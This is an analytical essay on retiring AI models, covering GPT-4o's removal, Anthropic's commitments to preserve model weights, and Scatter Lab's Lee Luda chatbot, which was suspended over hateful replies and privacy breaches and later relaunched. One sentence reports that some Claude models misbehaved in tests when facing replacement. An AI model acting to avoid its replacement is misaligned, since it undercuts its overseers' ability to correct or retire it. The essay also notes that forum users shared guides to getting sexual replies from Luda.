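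Low use is a believable reason to retire a model, but OpenAI may have had another. It had earlier said that GPT-5 improved on GPT-4o by reducing "emotional reliance", and the January announcement did not mention this. If worry about dependent users contributed to the decision, those users needed to know, because it affects whether they should look for a similar chatbot elsewhere.

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied reactions to the first removal in 1,482 English posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o, from 6 to 14 August 2025. Two researchers coded every post. About 27 percent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13 percent described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. One person who ran a creative business called the loss without notice a huge blow. The posts came from only 381 accounts, all belonging to people who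 had chosen to protest in public, so the percentages don't show how common attachment or dependence was among ChatGPT's users.

Lai also concludes that taking away people's choice helped turn private complaints into a campaign about users' rights. Lai's evidence is that posts with stronger language about lost choice also talked about rights more often. This correlation may exist because people who already cared about rights described the change as a loss of choice. Still, OpenAI could have kept GPT-4o as an option for a few months from the start, as it ended up doing.

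Protesters often called the new models cold. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of several GPT generations, tested that complaint and, as its title indicates, rejected it. But a new model can match the old one on a test of empathy and still feel unfamiliar to someone who talked to the old one every night. Others had practical objections. One commenter in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compares Japanese and English comments, complained that the new version struggled with reasoning and sometimes contradicted itself.

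Research on companion apps helps explain the grief. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* cites two studies of Replika, a chatbot that people use as a friend or partner. One interviewed 18 users, and the other followed 25 for 12 weeks and found that relationships with the chatbot generally grew gradually. Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023. Lai cites a case study in which users experienced the change as their companion's death, although the app was still running. After Soulmate AI closed, some users who believed their companion could exist outside the app tried to recreate it on another service.

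A group that runs a chatbot users have grown attached to should let them download their conversations and, if it is safe to keep the chatbot running, give them a few weeks to say goodbye. If the fault is dangerous, the group should close the chatbot at once but keep the download page open. A rollback or a new filter can also change the way the chatbot usually talks to people, so the group should announce these changes too.

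Since the retirement, outside researchers who want to know why so many people became attached to GPT-4o also can no longer test the version those people were talking to. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* points out that OpenAI never published a fixed copy of the later GPT-4o that people were using in 2025. The API offered that version only under the name "chatgpt-4o-latest", which OpenAI removed on 17 February 2026. The newest fixed version dates from November 2024.

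The same study used another OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, to classify 61,846 posts. That model is due to shut down on 14 January 2027 too, after which other researchers will probably be unable to repeat the classification exactly.

### Keeping the weights of retired models

In November 2025, Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to keep the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of future models that see significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to write a report on each retired model, including an interview with the model about its development and use.

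Anthropic's reasons included lost research and the downside for users who value a particular model. It was also concerned that some Claude models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement and, more speculatively, that models might have preferences that matter morally.

Storing weights is cheap, but running a model for the public is not, and Anthropic says the cost grows roughly in line with the number of models it serves. Its promise to preserve weights makes future access possible but doesn't grant any now. A researcher whose experiment used a retired Claude model still can't repeat it unless Anthropic agrees to run the model. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls the commitments excellent first steps but wants practical access to old models.

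Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to all paying users of its website, and to others by request through the API, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The company did not promise to do the same for other models.

A small lab could keep a saved copy of the model for two years and run other researchers' prompts on it once a month. Before taking the model down, it could also publish a few thousand prompts with the model's answers, so that people could check some later claims about the model without access to it.

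Keeping a withdrawn model is harder to justify if its weights contain private information. The Heron lab needs its faulty model to find out how people's addresses got into the weights, but those people want the model destroyed. The lab should keep one encrypted copy offline, limit access to the people investigating, and delete the copy when they and any regulator have finished with it.

### Lee Luda's three weeks in public

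The chatbot Lee Luda, also called Iruda, was withdrawn and later brought back. The South Korean company Scatter Lab released it on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020, with the persona of a 20-year-old female student. According to The Korea Times (2021), it attracted more than 750,000 users in three weeks, over 80 percent of them teenagers.

Oh's *Navigating Gendered Anthropomorphism in AI Ethics* traces the events that led Scatter Lab to suspend its chatbot Luda. On 30 December, within a week of Luda's release, a post about sexualising the chatbot appeared on a male-dominated forum, where users shared guides to getting sexual replies. Scatter Lab defended Luda on 8 January and kept it running. Users then showed that it made hateful remarks about lesbians, disabled people and pregnant women. Scatter Lab suspended the service on 11 January, only after it also emerged that the company had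 trained Luda on private messages.

The messages came from Science of Love, another Scatter Lab app. People uploaded their chats with a partner or a crush, and the app estimated how much affection the other person felt. Some users said Luda had disclosed real names, addresses and bank accounts.

In a statement quoted by Buaeri in *AI 'Iruda' Service Temporarily Suspended*, Scatter Lab apologised for the discriminatory remarks and said it would return after improving the service. It was more defensive about the messages. It said it had used them within the terms users had accepted, though it regretted not making this clear, and had already removed names, phone numbers and addresses.

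The timing suggests that the privacy allegations triggered the withdrawal, since Scatter Lab had kept Luda running through the earlier complaints. The company promised to bring Luda back, which made this a pause, but it set no date or condition for the return.

### What the regulator found

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission opened an investigation on 12 January, the day after the suspension. On 28 April 2021 it found eight violations of the privacy law and ordered Scatter Lab to pay 103.3 million won, about $92,900. *The First Case Where the Personal Information Protection Act was Applied*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, summarises the findings.

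Scatter Lab had trained its chatbot, Luda, on about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 users without deleting or encrypting the names, phone numbers and addresses in them. Luda chose its replies from a database of 100 million messages that women in their twenties had sent. The terms of the apps that collected the messages mentioned "new service development", but the commission decided that users could not have guessed from this phrase that their love messages would go into a chatbot.

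The findings contradict at least part of the company's January statement. Scatter Lab may have cleaned the database of replies Luda could send but not the data it was trained on, in which case the statement was true only of the replies. The company had also posted 1,431 messages on GitHub, containing 22 first names and 34 locations, and left them there for more than a year.

The penalty works out to about 172 won, or 15 cents, for each of the 600,000 users. The commission also issued corrective orders. Jo's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'* lists further violations, such as keeping the data of people who had closed their accounts.

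### What Scatter Lab deleted and rebuilt

Four days after the suspension, Scatter Lab promised to destroy Luda's reply database and its conversation model, but only after the investigations ended (Koo, in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded*). Waiting was right, because deleting them in January would have destroyed the regulator's evidence. The promise did not cover the original messages in the source apps, which the company would delete only for users who asked.

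By August 2021 the company said it had erased all the databases and conversations used to develop Luda. Its chief executive, Kim Jong-youn, told Chae (*Lee Lu-da 2.0*, 2021) that it was asking Science of Love users for consent again under new terms. The new Luda would learn from their messages but say only "completely new sentences". Three people would check whether each piece of training data was discriminatory.

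Kim also explained why testing had failed the first time. Scatter Lab had spent six months on a pilot with about 2,000 people and had banned the offensive keywords that came up, but 820,000 people then talked to Luda. If one user in 10,000 would have found a particular way to provoke a hateful reply, the pilot had only an 18 percent chance of including such a person, while the public release would have included about 82. A list of banned words also couldn't have caught all their phrasings.

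Scatter Lab relaunched Luda on its own platform on 27 October 2022, 21 months after the suspension, with a new model that generated each reply. The company had replaced personal details in the training data with pseudonyms, and it had added a system that detected abusive users and penalised them. It had also published an ethics checklist, which it wrote with a government research institute and others.

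Before the relaunch, the company tested the new Luda for about three weeks. Lee reports in *Controversial AI 'Iruda' on Discriminatory Remarks... Returns After Receiving Better Training* that the company checked a random sample of replies and judged 99.56 percent of them safe, above its target of 99 percent. The company also reported that people talked to the new version about 40 percent more each week than to the previous one. This increase measures Luda's popularity rather than its safety, and the first version had also been very popular.

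### Whether the return fixed both problems

Scatter Lab dealt with the hateful remarks fairly well by replacing the system that had produced them and auditing random replies against a numerical target. But a 99.56 percent safety rate still means about one unsafe reply in 227. Someone who received 300 replies in a day, as some users did, would have had a 73 percent chance of seeing at least one. Lee's report does not give the sample size or describe how bad the unsafe replies were. The company also seems never to have published a safety rate for the first Luda, so outsiders can't tell how much the new version improved.

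Scatter Lab fixed the privacy fault less completely. Once Luda generated new sentences, it was no longer designed to send a stranger's message word for word, and renewed consent addressed the regulator's main complaint. However, language models sometimes repeat their training text, so Scatter Lab needed to test how often Luda's generated sentences matched real messages. It could have searched a few million replies for long passages that also appeared in the training data.

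Every conversation on Science of Love involved two people, and, as Oh points out, only the one who uploaded it had consented. The other person had no way of knowing. Kim described asking the app's users again, which still leaves out the people they were talking to. Scatter Lab could have asked both people, or paid volunteers to write conversations for the purpose.

On 12 June 2025 the Seoul Eastern District Court ruled that Scatter Lab had not obtained meaningful consent to use the original data. The court rejected the company's arguments that it had sufficiently disguised the data and that training a chatbot was scientific research (Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*). It awarded the plaintiffs between 100,000 and 400,000 won each, and Scatter Lab appealed, as Lee (2025) reports in *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit*. If all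 600,000 users had received the lowest award, the total would have been almost 600 times the fine. The ruling concerns the first Luda, so it doesn't settle whether the data behind the second was lawful.

Oh raises another cause that Scatter Lab hardly discussed. The company had made Luda a young woman and trained it on messages from romantic relationships, which may have encouraged the sexual harassment and helps to explain how the chatbot responded to it. Scatter Lab's checklist dealt with this in one vague sentence, and the persona stayed the same. Penalties for abusive users address some of the behaviour, but the company could also have tested whether the persona mattered by comparing how often people harassed Luda and a version without a gender.
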